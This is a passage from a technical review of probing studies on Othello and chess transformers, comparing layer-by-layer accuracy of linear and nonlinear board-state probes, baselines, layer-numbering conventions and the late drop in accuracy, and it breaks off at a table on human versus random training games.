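# Layer-by-layer probe accuracy for board state in Othello and chess transformers

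## Game-playing sequence models and how their activations are probed

Othello-GPT and its chess counterparts are small transformers, the type of neural network behind large language models, trained only on lists of game moves, without being shown a board or given the rules. Researchers have found that their activations, the vectors they compute while processing a game, encode the board state, meaning what stands on each of the 64 squares after the moves so far. A small classifier called a probe can recover the board state from these activations. Because transformers consist of a stack of layers, one can train a separate probe at each layer and plot accuracy against depth, which gives the layer profile. Accuracy usually rises through the early layers, peaks in the middle or later ones, and falls before the output, sometimes by almost nothing and sometimes by several points.

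Games suit this kind of study because a rules program can compute the exact board from the move list after every ply (one move by one player), which gives a correct answer to check against. Nobody can do this for the events behind a newspaper article. *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues, 2021) made this argument for chess and tested its models only by prompting. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) used the simpler game of Othello and examined the model's activations, which are its internal vectors. Most later work builds on that paper.

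### How a transformer learns from move lists

A transformer takes a sequence of tokens, which are symbols from a fixed vocabulary, and outputs a probability for every symbol that could come next. During training, a program feeds it game records and compares its prediction at each position with the token that actually followed. The loss is large when the network gave that token a low probability, and gradient descent adjusts the network's weights to reduce it. The network trains on millions of games using only this loss.

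Inside, an embedding table first turns each token into a vector, 512 numbers long in Othello-GPT. The vector then passes through a series of blocks, each with two parts: several attention heads, which bring in information from other tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each token's vector on its own. Neither part replaces the vector. Each adds its output to it, so that if xₙ is the vector for a token after n blocks, and Att stands for the summed output of the heads,

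mₙ = xₙ + Att(xₙ)

xₙ₊₁ = mₙ + MLP(mₙ)

This running sum is the residual stream. Because the stream is a sum, any linear measurement of it splits into contributions from the embedding, the heads and the MLPs. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) use this property in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, and credit it to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. After the last block, an output matrix converts the final vector into one score per vocabulary item, and a softmax function turns the scores into probabilities.

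A causal mask stops the attention heads at token t from using later tokens, since otherwise the network could copy the next move during training instead of learning to predict it. The activation vector at the twentieth move of an Othello game therefore depends only on the first twenty moves. Those moves fully determine the board state, but the network has to compute it from them.

### Othello's rules and two ways to label a square

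In Othello, two players take turns placing discs, black on one side and white on the other, on an 8×8 board. The World Othello Federation's *Official rules for the game Othello* require each new disc to outflank at least one opposing disc, which means trapping a straight line of opposing discs (horizontal, vertical or diagonal) between the new disc and another of the same colour. All the trapped discs then flip to the mover's colour. A player who cannot outflank any disc forfeits the turn. Discs never move or leave the board, so an occupied square stays occupied, though its colour may change many times.

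*Othello* (Rose, 2005), a strategy book by a former world champion, describes an opening in which the label for one square changes on two consecutive moves. The game starts with black discs on d5 and e4 and white discs on d4 and e5. Black plays f5, which traps the white disc on e5 between d5 and f5 and flips it to black. White answers with f6, which traps the same disc on the diagonal between f6 and d4 and flips it back to white.

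Absolute labels record each square as black, white or empty, while relative labels record it as mine, yours or empty from the perspective of the player to move.

| Square | Start (Black to move) | After f5 (White to move) | After f6 (Black to move) |
|---|---|---|---|
| e5 | white / yours | black / yours | white / yours |
| d5 | black / mine | black / yours | black / mine |
| d4 | white / yours | white / mine | white / yours |
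| f5 | empty / empty | black / yours | black / mine |

A disc's relative label records whether it belongs to the player about to move, so the label changes at every ply for the disc on d5, which never flips, and stays the same for the disc on e5, which flips twice. Nanda and colleagues showed that a simple probe reads relative labels well from Othello-GPT but does poorly on black and white, even though relative labels look odd to a human player.

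*Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) uses the same scheme but names the labels current, opponent and empty. A probe's score is the same whether "mine" refers to the player about to move or the one who has just moved, because swapping the two names throughout doesn't change what the probe has to learn. Forfeited turns cause a small problem because both papers assign the labels by odd and even timesteps. A forfeited turn leaves no token in the record, so the labels can stop matching the side to move.

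Square names can also mislead, because Li and colleagues use a mirror image of the standard Othello board, which doesn't change the game. They list Black's possible first moves as C5, D6, E3 and F4, whereas the official ones are c4, d3, e6 and f5.

### Three ways to write a game as tokens

Othello has the plainest format, with one token per move naming the square played. Four of the 64 squares start out occupied, so the vocabulary has 60 tokens. The record doesn't include flips. In the opening "f5, f6", for example, each move flips the disc on e5, but a model has to infer both colour changes from the geometry of the moves.

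Universal Chess Interface (UCI) notation writes a chess move as its starting and ending squares, as in "e2e4 e7e5 g1f3". Toshniwal and colleagues split this into e2, e4, e7, e5, g1, f3, so an ordinary ply takes two tokens. They also tried a delimiter token between moves, but dropped it because removing it did no harm and shortened the sequences. *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models* (Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar, 2026) uses nearly the same scheme, with 72 tokens: the 64 squares, four letters for the piece a pawn promotes to, and four special symbols. A promotion adds a third token to its ply.

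*Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) uses ordinary game notation (PGN), fed in one character at a time. The vocabulary is 32 characters, and a game can be up to 1,023 characters long. The three plies "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3" take 13 tokens in this format, compared with six in UCI. Several of the 13 are delimiters, such as the full stop after a move number, that are not part of any move.

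The two chess notations also leave out different information, which has to be inferred from the board. UCI gives the origin square but not the piece, so after the token f1 a model can only continue legally if its activations somehow encode that a bishop stands there. PGN gives the piece but usually not the origin square, so a reader has to know which knight can reach f3 to interpret "Nf3".

### The models

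| Model | Input | Blocks | Width | Training data | Legal moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, synthetic | Othello, one token per move | 8 | 512 | 20 million games of random legal moves | 99.99% |
| Li and colleagues, championship | Othello, one token per move | 8 | 512 | about 112,000 human tournament games | 94.83% |
| Karvonen, smaller | chess, PGN characters | 8 | 512 | 16 million Lichess games | 99.6% |
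| Karvonen, larger | chess, PGN characters | 16 | 512 | the same 16 million | 99.8% |
| Davis and colleagues | chess, UCI squares | 12 | 768 | 94 million Lichess games | 99.9% |

(Lichess is a public chess server that publishes its games. The Othello figures give the share of positions where the model's single likeliest move was legal.)

These models are all tiny by current standards, with about 25 million parameters in the 8-block versions. They also learn different things, which matters when comparing their accuracy profiles across layers. In the synthetic Othello games every legal move is equally likely, so the best prediction spreads probability evenly over the legal moves and ignores strategy. The models trained on human games have to predict what a person would play. Karvonen's larger model does this well enough to score 64% against the chess engine Stockfish at its weakest setting,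 which is roughly a 1300-rated opponent.

Memorisation does not explain why the synthetic model predicts legal moves. Li and colleagues retrained it without any games that start with C5, which make up a quarter of the game tree, and it still made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time on games it could not have seen. The championship model is much weaker. Karvonen suspected that it had too few training games, so the chess data set is about 120 times larger than the main Othello collection.

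The synthetic model of 2022 is still the standard one to study, although newer models exist. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, used it in November 2026 to study how illegal moves show up in the activations. Among the newer work, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained Othello models with as few as one block. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) covers larger architectures such as LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, trained models on altered rules and on a version of the game with scrambled tokens.

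### Probes

A probe takes the residual-stream vector x for one token at one layer and outputs a probability for each possible content of one square. The linear version is

p = softmax(Wx)

where W is a matrix of learned weights. For Othello, W gives three scores per square. Each label thus gets its own direction in the space of activations, and its score measures how far x points along that direction. A probe for the whole board at one layer has 512 × 64 × 3 = 98,304 weights, which leaves it little room to do any computing of its own. The nonlinear version puts a hidden layer in between:

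p = softmax(W₁ ReLU(W₂x))

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, which lets the probe combine features in ways a single matrix cannot. When a linear probe succeeds, the information is linearly accessible, which is a stronger condition than being present in the activations.

Chess needs 13 classes per square (empty, or one of six piece types in either colour), so chess and Othello accuracies are not directly comparable. Karvonen trains one set of probes on White's moves and another on Black's. Davis and colleagues train five sets, two for each side's moves (one for the first square and one for the second) and one for promotions. When a set covers only one side's moves, "mine" always means the same colour, so relative labels (mine or the opponent's) are equivalent to absolute ones (white or black).

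The procedure is nearly the same across papers. The experimenter freezes the model, runs recorded games through it, and saves the residual stream at chosen tokens and at every layer. A program that implements the game's rules computes the true board for each saved vector. The experimenter then trains a separate probe for each layer and measures its accuracy as the share of squares it classifies correctly on held-out data. A plot of accuracy by layer is called the layer profile. The peak layer is the one with the highest accuracy, and the late decline is the drop in accuracy from that layer to the last.

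The data used to train and test the probes varies more between studies. Karvonen used 10,000 games for training and another 10,000 for testing. Nanda and colleagues trained on up to 3.5 million games, though their probes converged after about 100,000 samples, and tested on 1,000 unseen games. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) used only 1,000 games in total for its Othello probes, 60% of them for training. Li and colleagues describe a random 8:2 split of individual activation–square pairs, so positions from one game could appear in both the training and test sets, which is a less strict test than holding out whole games. Davis and colleagues sampled only the last five tokens of each game, relying on the games' varying lengths to cover different stages of play.

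### Logit lens and intervention

The logit lens is a way to inspect a model's middle layers that, unlike a probe, needs no training. In *interpreting GPT*, nostalgebraist (2020) applied the output matrix that the language model GPT-2 uses on its last layer to earlier layers, to see what the model would predict if it stopped there. In a game model, this gives a ranking of moves at every layer. Nanda and colleagues used these rankings to find the earliest layer where the top-ranked moves are exactly the legal ones. The lens shows only information that is already in the form of a prediction, whereas a probe can detect board information in other forms.

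Neither method establishes that the model uses what the experimenter finds. For that, researchers change the activations during a run and check whether the predictions change to match, which is an intervention. Li and colleagues pick a square, choose a new content for it, and repeatedly shift x in the direction that makes a nonlinear probe report the altered board:

x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x

Here L is the probe's loss measured against the altered board and α is a step size. The intervention edits the last token's vector at a starting layer and at each layer after it, because later blocks would otherwise restore the old board from unedited activations. With a linear probe, a single addition x′ = x + αd is enough, where d is the probe's direction for the wanted label. The error score is the number of false positives plus false negatives when the model's top N predictions are compared with the N legal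 moves on the altered board. Karvonen's chess version deletes a piece that the model was about to move and checks whether the model's new moves are legal without that piece.

### Counting layers

Here layer n means the residual stream after the n-th block, and layer 0 is the embedding, so an 8-block model has layers 0 to 8. The papers number layers differently, and an off-by-one error matters because the late decline in probe accuracy may span a single block.

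Li and colleagues number their vectors 1 to 8 in the same way, and Davis and colleagues list "Embed" followed by 1 to 12, so their layer numbers need no conversion. Karvonen's list of single-layer interventions runs from 1 to 8, but its caption attributes the fifth entry's success rate to "layer 4", which suggests that Karvonen counts layers from zero. Any layer that Karvonen names may be one higher in the convention used here.

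Nanda and colleagues number their columns 0 to 7, but the rows seem to count layers differently. For absolute labels, a linear probe gets 62.2% accuracy in column 0. Always guessing the most likely content of each square at that point in the game gets 61.8%, so 62.2% is about what a probe should get from an embedding that reflects a single move, and column 0 is layer 0. For relative labels, column 0 shows 90.9%, which no probe could reach from the embedding because it contains nothing about the earlier moves. The relative-label row almost certainly starts after the first block, so its columns 0 to 7 are layers 1 to 8.

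## What a probe accuracy figure does and does not show

Two linear probes on the same Othello-GPT activations can score 75% and 99%, depending only on how the experimenter labels the discs. A probe on an untrained network scores nearly 75%, so the lower score is weak evidence of even partial success. Accuracies from different layers or papers therefore need some arithmetic before they can be compared.

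### Why "black" is harder to read than "mine"

Take a disc on some square and describe it with two variables. Let s be +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. Let r be +1 when the disc belongs to the player to move and −1 when it belongs to the opponent. The disc's colour, counting black as +1 and white as −1, is the product of the two:

| Player to move | Disc belongs to | s | r | s × r | Colour |
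|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | player to move | +1 | +1 | +1 | black |
| Black | opponent | +1 | −1 | −1 | white |
| White | player to move | −1 | +1 | −1 | white |
| White | opponent | −1 | −1 | +1 | black |

A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant. If the activations hold s and r along separate directions, the probe computes a + bs + dr for some constants a, b and d, and the result must be positive for black discs and negative for white ones. The two black rows require a + b + d > 0 and a − b − d > 0, and adding them gives a > 0. The two white rows require a + b − d < 0 and a − b + d < 0, and adding them gives a < 0. Since a cannot be both positive and negative, no choice of weights works. This is the exclusive-or (XOR) problem, a standard example of a function that a linear classifier cannot learn.

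The same reasoning explains the figure of 75%. After t moves, 60 − t squares are empty, which averages about 47% of the board over a game. Empty squares are easy to detect, because a square is empty until its token appears in the move list. Nanda and colleagues could tell empty from occupied squares with 98.9% accuracy after the first block's attention heads. A probe that got every empty square right and guessed the colour of every disc at random would score 47% plus half of 53%, or about 73%. Their linear probes on absolute labels score between 74.4% and 75.0% at every layer they list after the embedding, so these probes detect which squares are occupied but almost nothing about colour.

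A network could still compute the product itself and store black and white in their own directions. A linear probe would find those directions and score well, so the probe's failure is evidence that Othello-GPT doesn't store colour this way.

Training a probe only on one player's turns removes the problem because s is then constant. The colour equals r on Black's turns and −r on White's, and both are linear. In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda trained separate probes on odd and even moves and got near-perfect accuracy from each. The two probes were nearly negatives of each other, as r and −r should be, and the odd-move probe worked fairly well on even moves once Nanda swapped its labels. The clue to this pattern was a single neuron that responded to white on D1 with black on E2 on odd moves, and to the opposite colours on even moves. Nanda left out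 the first and last five moves of each game, which makes the task somewhat easier than the one Li and colleagues set.

Nonlinear probes do not need this trick, because a hidden layer can multiply. For variables that are only ever +1 or −1,

s × r = ReLU(s + r) + ReLU(−s − r) − 1

so two hidden units are enough. Nanda suspected that the nonlinear probes of Li and colleagues were doing something like this, reading r and s from the activations and combining them. Their 98.3% on absolute labels would then be partly the probe's own work. Li and colleagues also found that accuracy rose as they added hidden units, so two nonlinear profiles are comparable only if the probes are the same size.

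### What a probe can score without tracking the board

The simplest baseline for probe accuracy is to guess that every square is empty. Li and colleagues give two conflicting error rates for this guess, 52.95% in the main text and 47% in a footnote. Counting squares confirms the main-text figure, since the guess is wrong about 53% of the time and right about 47%. The guess's accuracy falls from 92% after the first move to 2% after the fifty-ninth, so a test set with more opening positions has a higher baseline than one with more endgame positions.

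An untrained network gives a higher baseline. Li and colleagues trained probes on a copy of Othello-GPT with random weights and got 71% to 73% with linear probes and about 74% with nonlinear ones. They say this is because a random network still passes on some information about which moves were played. The scores are close to the 73% calculated above for perfect knowledge of which squares are occupied and no knowledge of the colours. On the trained network, their best linear probe reached 79.6%, a gain of about seven points. The gain with nonlinear probes was about 24 points.

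In the untrained network, the linear probe's error rises from 26.7% at layer 1 to 28.9% at layer 8, so accuracy can fall by about two points across layers even in a network that has learned nothing. Nanda and colleagues list much lower accuracies for their random network, 34% to 37%. That is worse than always guessing "empty", which any properly fitted probe could learn to do. Either the probe failed to train or the figures are error rates, so they are not a usable baseline.

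Pranjal Garg built a more demanding floor in *How High Is 0.6?*. Garg gave a simple classifier a summary of the moves that leaves out every flip. For each square, the summary records whether anyone has played there, which player it was and how many moves ago, along with the move number and the square's distance from the latest move. This amounts to the board as it would look if discs never changed colour. Garg then fitted one linear classifier per square on the summary, on the activations, and on both together:

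| Labels | Placement summary | Activations | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute (block 5) | 0.768 | 0.745 | 0.767 |
| Relative (block 6) | 0.808 | 0.986 | 0.989 |

(Garg tested the embedding and all eight blocks, so these are most likely layers 5 and 6 in the convention used here.)

With absolute labels, the activations do worse than the summary and add nothing to it, but with relative labels they add 18 points. Those points come from the flips, the part of Othello that takes real computation, so this comparison is much better evidence for board tracking than the raw accuracy of 0.986.

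Garg turns the comparison into a single number, the share of the available headroom that a probe recovers:

U = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The ceiling is the best possible score given the full input. In Othello it is exactly 1, because the moves determine the board. The linear floor, fitted once across all squares, is 0.803, so the relative probe recovers (0.986 − 0.803) / (1 − 0.803), or about 93%, of the gap between floor and ceiling. The absolute probe scores below the floor, at −7%. A nonlinear probe on absolute labels scores 0.892 and recovers 45% of the gap between a nonlinear version of the floor and the ceiling.

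The result depends on what goes into the summary. A nonlinear classifier scores 0.62 from the move number and the square's position, 0.66 when Garg adds the last four moves, and 0.80 with full placement. It would score higher if the summary included rough guesses at flips, which would leave the probe less room to do better. But the probe scores are probably too low, because Garg had only about 4,700 training positions per square.

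Garg reports one layer for each kind of label, so the paper contains no layer profile. But the floor depends only on the moves, so it is the same at every layer, and subtracting it doesn't change which layer has the highest accuracy. The headroom above the floor is about 0.2, so each percentage point of raw accuracy is 5% of the headroom. Nanda and colleagues' relative probe scores 90.9% at layer 1, which is a little over half of the headroom above Garg's floor. This is a rough estimate because the two papers used different probes and test games.

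Chess has a different baseline accuracy from Othello. At least 32 of the 64 squares are always empty, and early in a game most pieces are still on their starting squares. A token's position in the text is a good indicator of how many moves have been played, so a probe can predict much of an early board without any information about which moves they were.

Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) measured this effect with sparse autoencoders in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set, here 4,096 or 8,192. The team found directions that indicated a particular piece on a particular square with at least 95% precision, and used them to rebuild the board. They scored the result with F1, which combines the share of predicted pieces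 that were correct with the share of actual pieces found. At layer 1 of a chess model, F1 was 0.52 with pieces on their starting squares included and 0.01 without them.

The correction is tiny at the top of the scale, where leaving out starting squares and blank squares lowered the linear probe's F1 from 0.99 to 0.98. An uncorrected chess profile therefore probably starts too high, which makes the rise through the early layers look smaller than it is.

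Baseline scores also vary by property. On a chess model with random weights, a linear probe scored 0.26 for the board state, compared with 0.98 on the trained model. It scored 0.85 for whether the player to move still has a queen and 0.89 for castling rights, compared with 1.00 for both on the trained model. Karvonen and colleagues point out that such properties correlate with the move number or with particular strings in the text, such as "0-0" for castling.

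### From squares to whole boards

A small difference in per-square accuracy can mean a large difference in how often a probe gets the whole board right. If a probe is right on each square with probability p, and errors on different squares are independent, it gets the whole board right with probability p⁶⁴.

| Per-square accuracy | Where it comes from | Wrong squares per board | Whole boards right, if errors are independent |
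|---|---|---|---|
| 99.6% | Nanda and colleagues, linear, relative labels, peak layer | 0.26 | 77% |
| 99.5% | the same probes, last layer | 0.32 | 73% |
| 98.3% | Li and colleagues, nonlinear, absolute labels, peak layer | 1.09 | 33% |
| 95.4% | the same probes, last layer | 2.94 | 5% |

Probe accuracy falls in the late layers by 0.1 points in one case and 2.9 points in the other. The first drop lowers the share of perfect boards from 77.4% to 72.6%, and the second lowers it from a third to a twentieth.

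Probe errors on different squares are not independent, so per-square accuracy does not determine how many boards are entirely correct. In a blog post, *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation*, Karvonen reported a probe that classified 99.2% of squares correctly, and a commenter replied that this is consistent with getting only 50% of positions right. Assuming independence gives 60% (0.992^64), but the commenter's figure is also possible. At 99.2%, a board has 0.51 wrong squares on average. If no board had more than one error, about 49% of boards would be perfect. If the errors all fell on the same few boards, the figure could approach 99%.

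In Othello, errors almost certainly cluster in certain positions. One move can flip a whole line of discs, so a network that gets the move's effect wrong is likely to have several squares wrong at once. Nanda and colleagues also found that probe accuracy drops towards the end of the game. If all the errors behind a 99.6% average fell in a quarter of the positions, accuracy there would be 98.4% and about 36% of those boards would be perfect. The overall share of perfect boards would then be 84%, not 77%. Differences in difficulty between squares have the opposite effect, but it is negligible at error rates this low. The percentages in the table are therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

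Counting the boards with all 64 squares correct avoids the problem. *Chess-World-Model* (2026), a benchmark built on 10 million games, does this for networks that output the position themselves, without a probe. A transformer got the whole board right 81.25% of the time, and Mamba-3, a different type of network, did so 92.08% of the time. If errors on different squares were independent, 81.25% would correspond to about 99.7% accuracy per square, which would look almost perfect in a layer profile.

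Some published scores can't be converted at all. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) uses regression probes for Othello and scores them by the Pearson correlation between predicted and true values. Its scores are lower than those of Nanda and colleagues. The paper attributes this to the different measure and to a smaller model with six blocks, but the scores alone are not enough to separate the two effects.

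### Whether the network uses what the probe finds

The general objection to probing is that a probe only measures a correlation between activations and labels. A probe with enough capacity can compute the board state itself. Nanda's extreme case is a probe powerful enough to extract the list of moves from the activations and compute the board from scratch. Its accuracy would be perfect, but would not show whether the network had computed the board.

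No activation vector can contain more information about the board than the moves do. When accuracy rises with depth, the board is becoming easier to read at the probed token, partly because attention has brought in information from earlier moves and partly because later blocks have computed the flips. When a linear probe's accuracy falls, the activations may still encode the board in a form that the probe can't read. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) makes this point about linear probes in general.

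Researchers guard against an overly capable probe by keeping it simple and by giving it a control task. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes a control task in which the experimenter assigns random labels to word types and trains the same probe on them. A probe that learns these labels well is memorising, so only the gap between its real score and its control score, called its selectivity, counts as evidence that the network encodes the property. The Othello and chess studies mostly use an untrained network as the control instead, which tests how much of the score comes from the input and the probe together.

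Neither precaution shows whether the network uses the information a probe finds. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) gives an example from transformers that process nested brackets. Probes could read the nesting depth, a distance measure, and the top of the stack (the most recent bracket still open) from the activations. Removing the directions for depth and distance had almost no effect on performance, but blocking the attention link that carries the top of the stack made performance collapse.

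Large language models also show a gap between what a probe can decode and what affects the model's output. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and Sinha, 2026) studies a probe that predicts whether a statement is true from the activations of Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The paper uses a sparse autoencoder to split the activations into features, then ranks the features by how closely they match the probe's direction and, separately, by how much they affect the model's output. The two rankings overlapped by about 12%. Disabling features that ranked high on both flipped the output in up to 27% of cases, compared with 6% for features that ranked high only on similarity to the probe's direction and 1% for random features.

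In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yifei Yuan and Anders Søgaard avoid probes, arguing that they can pick up spurious correlations and don't show how a network arranges its information as a whole. They instead learned a linear map from one Othello model's final-layer vectors to another's and measured how well the two sets then matched. The method shows that different models arrive at similar representations, but it uses only the final layer, so it can't produce a layer-by-layer profile.

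The more common remedy is intervention. Li and colleagues and Nanda and colleagues both edited the board state in Othello-GPT's activations, and the predicted moves changed to fit the edited board with few errors. That is good evidence that the network uses the board state, but an accuracy profile alone doesn't show which layers matter for this. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines vision transformers that count objects in images. In the middle layers, the tokens for image patches containing objects influenced the model's answer, although a probe could read the count from them only weakly. In the final layers, a probe could read the count from these tokens accurately, but they no longer influenced the answer. If game models behave the same way, the layer where probe accuracy peaks may not be the one whose board information determines the move.

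## Layer-by-layer results in Othello models

Four groups have published accuracies for probes at successive layers of an eight-block Othello transformer. The table shows the percentage of squares that each probe labels correctly. Layer 0 is the embedding, and layer 8 is the vector passed to the output matrix. Li and colleagues reported error rates, so their rows show 100 minus the published figures. A dash means the source gives no number for that layer.

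| Source and model | Probe, labels | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, synthetic | nonlinear, absolute | 88.7 | 92.5 | 95.2 | 96.6 | 97.6 | 98.2 | 98.3 | 95.4 |
| Li and colleagues, championship | nonlinear, absolute | 87.2 | 89.7 | 90.5 | 90.6 | 90.2 | 89.5 | 88.6 | 87.6 |
| Li and colleagues, random weights | nonlinear, absolute | 74.5 | 74.6 | 74.5 | 74.2 | 74.0 | 73.8 | 73.8 | 73.6 |
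| Nanda and colleagues, synthetic | nonlinear, absolute | 88.6 | 93.3 | 96.3 | 97.5 | 98.3 | 98.7 | 98.3 | – |
| Li and colleagues, synthetic | linear, absolute | 78.1 | 79.5 | 79.6 | 79.4 | 78.9 | 78.4 | 77.8 | 76.9 |
| Li and colleagues, championship | linear, absolute | 75.8 | 76.2 | 76.3 | 76.4 | 76.4 | 76.3 | 76.2 | 75.7 |
| Nanda and colleagues, synthetic | linear, absolute | 74.8 | 74.9 | 75.0 | 75.0 | 74.9 | 74.8 | 74.4 | – |
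| Nanda and colleagues, synthetic | linear, relative | 90.9 | 94.8 | 97.2 | 98.3 | 99.0 | 99.4 | 99.6 | 99.5 |
| *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* | linear, relative | 90.8 | 94.8 | 97.1 | 98.3 | 99.1 | 99.5 | 99.5 | 99.5 |
| Cao and colleagues, synthetic | linear, relative | – | – | – | – | – | 99.40 | 99.48 | 99.43 |

The table starts at layer 1 because only Nanda and colleagues give figures for the embedding. Their probes on absolute labels scored 63.4% (nonlinear) and 62.2% (linear) there. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* also reports results for linear probes on absolute labels, which peaked at 75.8% at layer 2 and fell to 74.9% by layer 7.

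Both Nanda and colleagues and Cao and colleagues probed the synthetic model that Li and colleagues released, so three of the four groups studied the same network. The network in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* is the same size and also learned from about 20 million random games, but it was trained separately.

### Matching the layer numbers

The placement of the rows from Nanda and colleagues is inferred. As explained earlier, their columns 0 to 7 seem to start at the embedding for absolute labels but after the first block for relative ones. The logit-lens results in the same paper use columns 1 to 8, so its numbering is not uniform. The other groups' tables provide an independent check.

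If the nonlinear row starts at the embedding, its columns 1 to 7 should match layers 1 to 7 in Li and colleagues, who used the same kind of probe on the same network. They match to within 1.1 points, with a gap of 0.1 at layer 1 and none at layer 7. Shifting the row by one layer would pair 63.4% with 88.7%. The row therefore almost certainly stops at layer 7, before the last block.

The relative row fits only with the shift, when its columns are read as layers 1 to 8 instead of 0 to 7. With the shift, it stays within 0.1 points of the figures in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* at every layer. Without it, the row would be 4.0 points too high at layer 1 and 2.4 too high at layer 2. Cao and colleagues' three figures, for blocks 5, 6 and 7 counting from zero, line up with the row's last three columns. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes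 the row as exceeding 99% "from the end of layer four onwards", which agrees if the blocks in that paper are also numbered from zero.

Two rows of one published table are probably offset by one layer, with column 7 describing the network before its last block in the nonlinear row and after it in the relative row. If so, Nanda and colleagues have no nonlinear figure for layer 8, the only layer where Li and colleagues saw a large fall in accuracy in the synthetic model.

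### How accuracy rises

The first block produces the largest gain. Nanda and colleagues' probe for telling empty squares from occupied ones improves from 76.8% accuracy at the embedding to the 98.9% mentioned earlier, so most of the errors left at layer 1 must be about who owns a disc. Roughly 53% of squares hold a disc on average over a game, so an overall error of 9.1% means the relative probe mislabels about 17% of discs at layer 1, compared with 50% for guessing. By the same calculation, it mislabels about 3% of discs at layer 4 and under 1% at layer 7.

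The probe's error rate keeps falling steadily through layer 7, although accuracy appears to level off around layer 4 because later blocks add fewer and fewer percentage points. Under relative labels, the error rate is 9.1, 5.2, 2.8, 1.7, 1.0, 0.6 and 0.4% at layers 1 to 7, so each block after the first removes between a third and just under half of the remaining errors. The average board has 5.8 wrong squares at layer 1, 1.1 at layer 4 and 0.26 at layer 7, so the last three blocks help considerably in recovering complete boards.

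The nonlinear probes on absolute labels improve more slowly. Each block up to layer 6 removes between a quarter and a little over a third of the remaining errors, and the seventh lowers the error rate only from 1.8% to 1.7%.

Linear probes on absolute labels hardly improve, for the reason given earlier. The linear scores from Li and colleagues are three to five points above those from Nanda and colleagues at every layer from 1 to 7, although both groups used the same network and labels. The groups trained their probes and split their data differently, and either difference could explain the gap. The gap is larger than any late decline in the table, so small differences in level between papers mean little. Comparisons within a row are safer because one group made all of its measurements in the same way.

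### The late decline under different probes

The nonlinear probe on the synthetic model has the largest single-block drop in accuracy in the table. Its error rises from 1.7% at layer 7 to 4.6% at layer 8, about the same as at layer 3. Li and colleagues repeated the probing experiment 100 times with different random seeds and found standard deviations of 0.05 points at both layers, so random variation in probe training does not explain the 2.9-point drop. The seeds presumably varied the probes and not the transformer. If so, the standard deviations do not show how much the drop would vary between separately trained transformers.

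In the synthetic model, accuracy at layers 6 and 7 differs by 0.1 points, and the standard deviation at layer 6 is 0.09, so either could be the true peak. In their appendix, Li and colleagues write that accuracy "peaks at midway", as it does for many linguistic properties in language models. This description fits the championship model, which peaks at layer 4, much better than the synthetic one.

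With a linear probe on relative labels, the reported decline over the same last block is at most about 0.1 points. Nanda and colleagues measured a fall from 99.6% to 99.5%, though with rounding the true change could be anything from almost nothing to almost 0.2 points. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* reports 99.5% at layers 6, 7 and 8. Cao and colleagues give more precise figures, which fall by 0.05 points after layer 7, or about 1,900 of the 3.7 million squares they tested. They describe the profile as flat across the top of the network. That is fair, because a second linear probe that they fitted at layer 6, on a different test set, scored 99.37% where the first had scored 99.40%, so a difference in set-up can move a score by more than half the size of the decline.

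Cao and colleagues also replayed each game to work out whose turn it was, which avoids the problem with forfeited turns described earlier. Their scores differ from those of Nanda and colleagues by at most about 0.1 points, so forfeits have little effect on the profile.

The 2.9-point fall and the fall of at most about 0.1 points come from the same network at the same layers. A single matrix still recovers 99.5% of the board from layer 8, so the board cannot have disappeared there. A small nonlinear probe must be less able to decode black and white from that layer's activations, and a later section covers possible reasons. The evidence for the larger fall is thin, because none of the other three groups reports a nonlinear figure for layer 8.

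Linear probes on absolute labels also lose accuracy in later layers, but this is weak evidence about what the network has learned. Li and colleagues' linear probe loses 2.7 points between layer 3 and layer 8 of the synthetic model, not much more than the loss of about two points on a network with random weights. The nonlinear probe, by contrast, loses only 1.0 point from its best layer to its last on the random network, including 0.2 in the last block, compared with 2.9 in the trained network.

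### Human games and random games

Probe accuracy is lower for the championship model than for the synthetic model, and it starts to fall much earlier. It peaks at layer 4, where the probe labels 90.6% of squares correctly and gets about six squares per board wrong. Accuracy then falls by 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0 points over the next four blocks, which leaves layer 8 only 0.4 points above layer 1. The total drop of 3.0 points is close to the synthetic model's 2.9, but the synthetic model's drop happens in a single block.

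The synthetic model was trained on nearly 180 times as many games as the other model, so the training sets differ in size as well as in kind. The results therefore don't establish that a network trained to predict good moves, and not merely legal ones, stops representing the board earlier.

*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* contains no board-probe profile, but its authors retrained several architectures on different numbers of games from both collections, which helps to separate the two causes. Their results for GPT-2 without language pretraining show how often the top-ranked move was illegal:

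| Training games | Human tournament games | Random legal games |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 49.8% | 49.2% |
| 20,000 | 17.7% | 26.8% |
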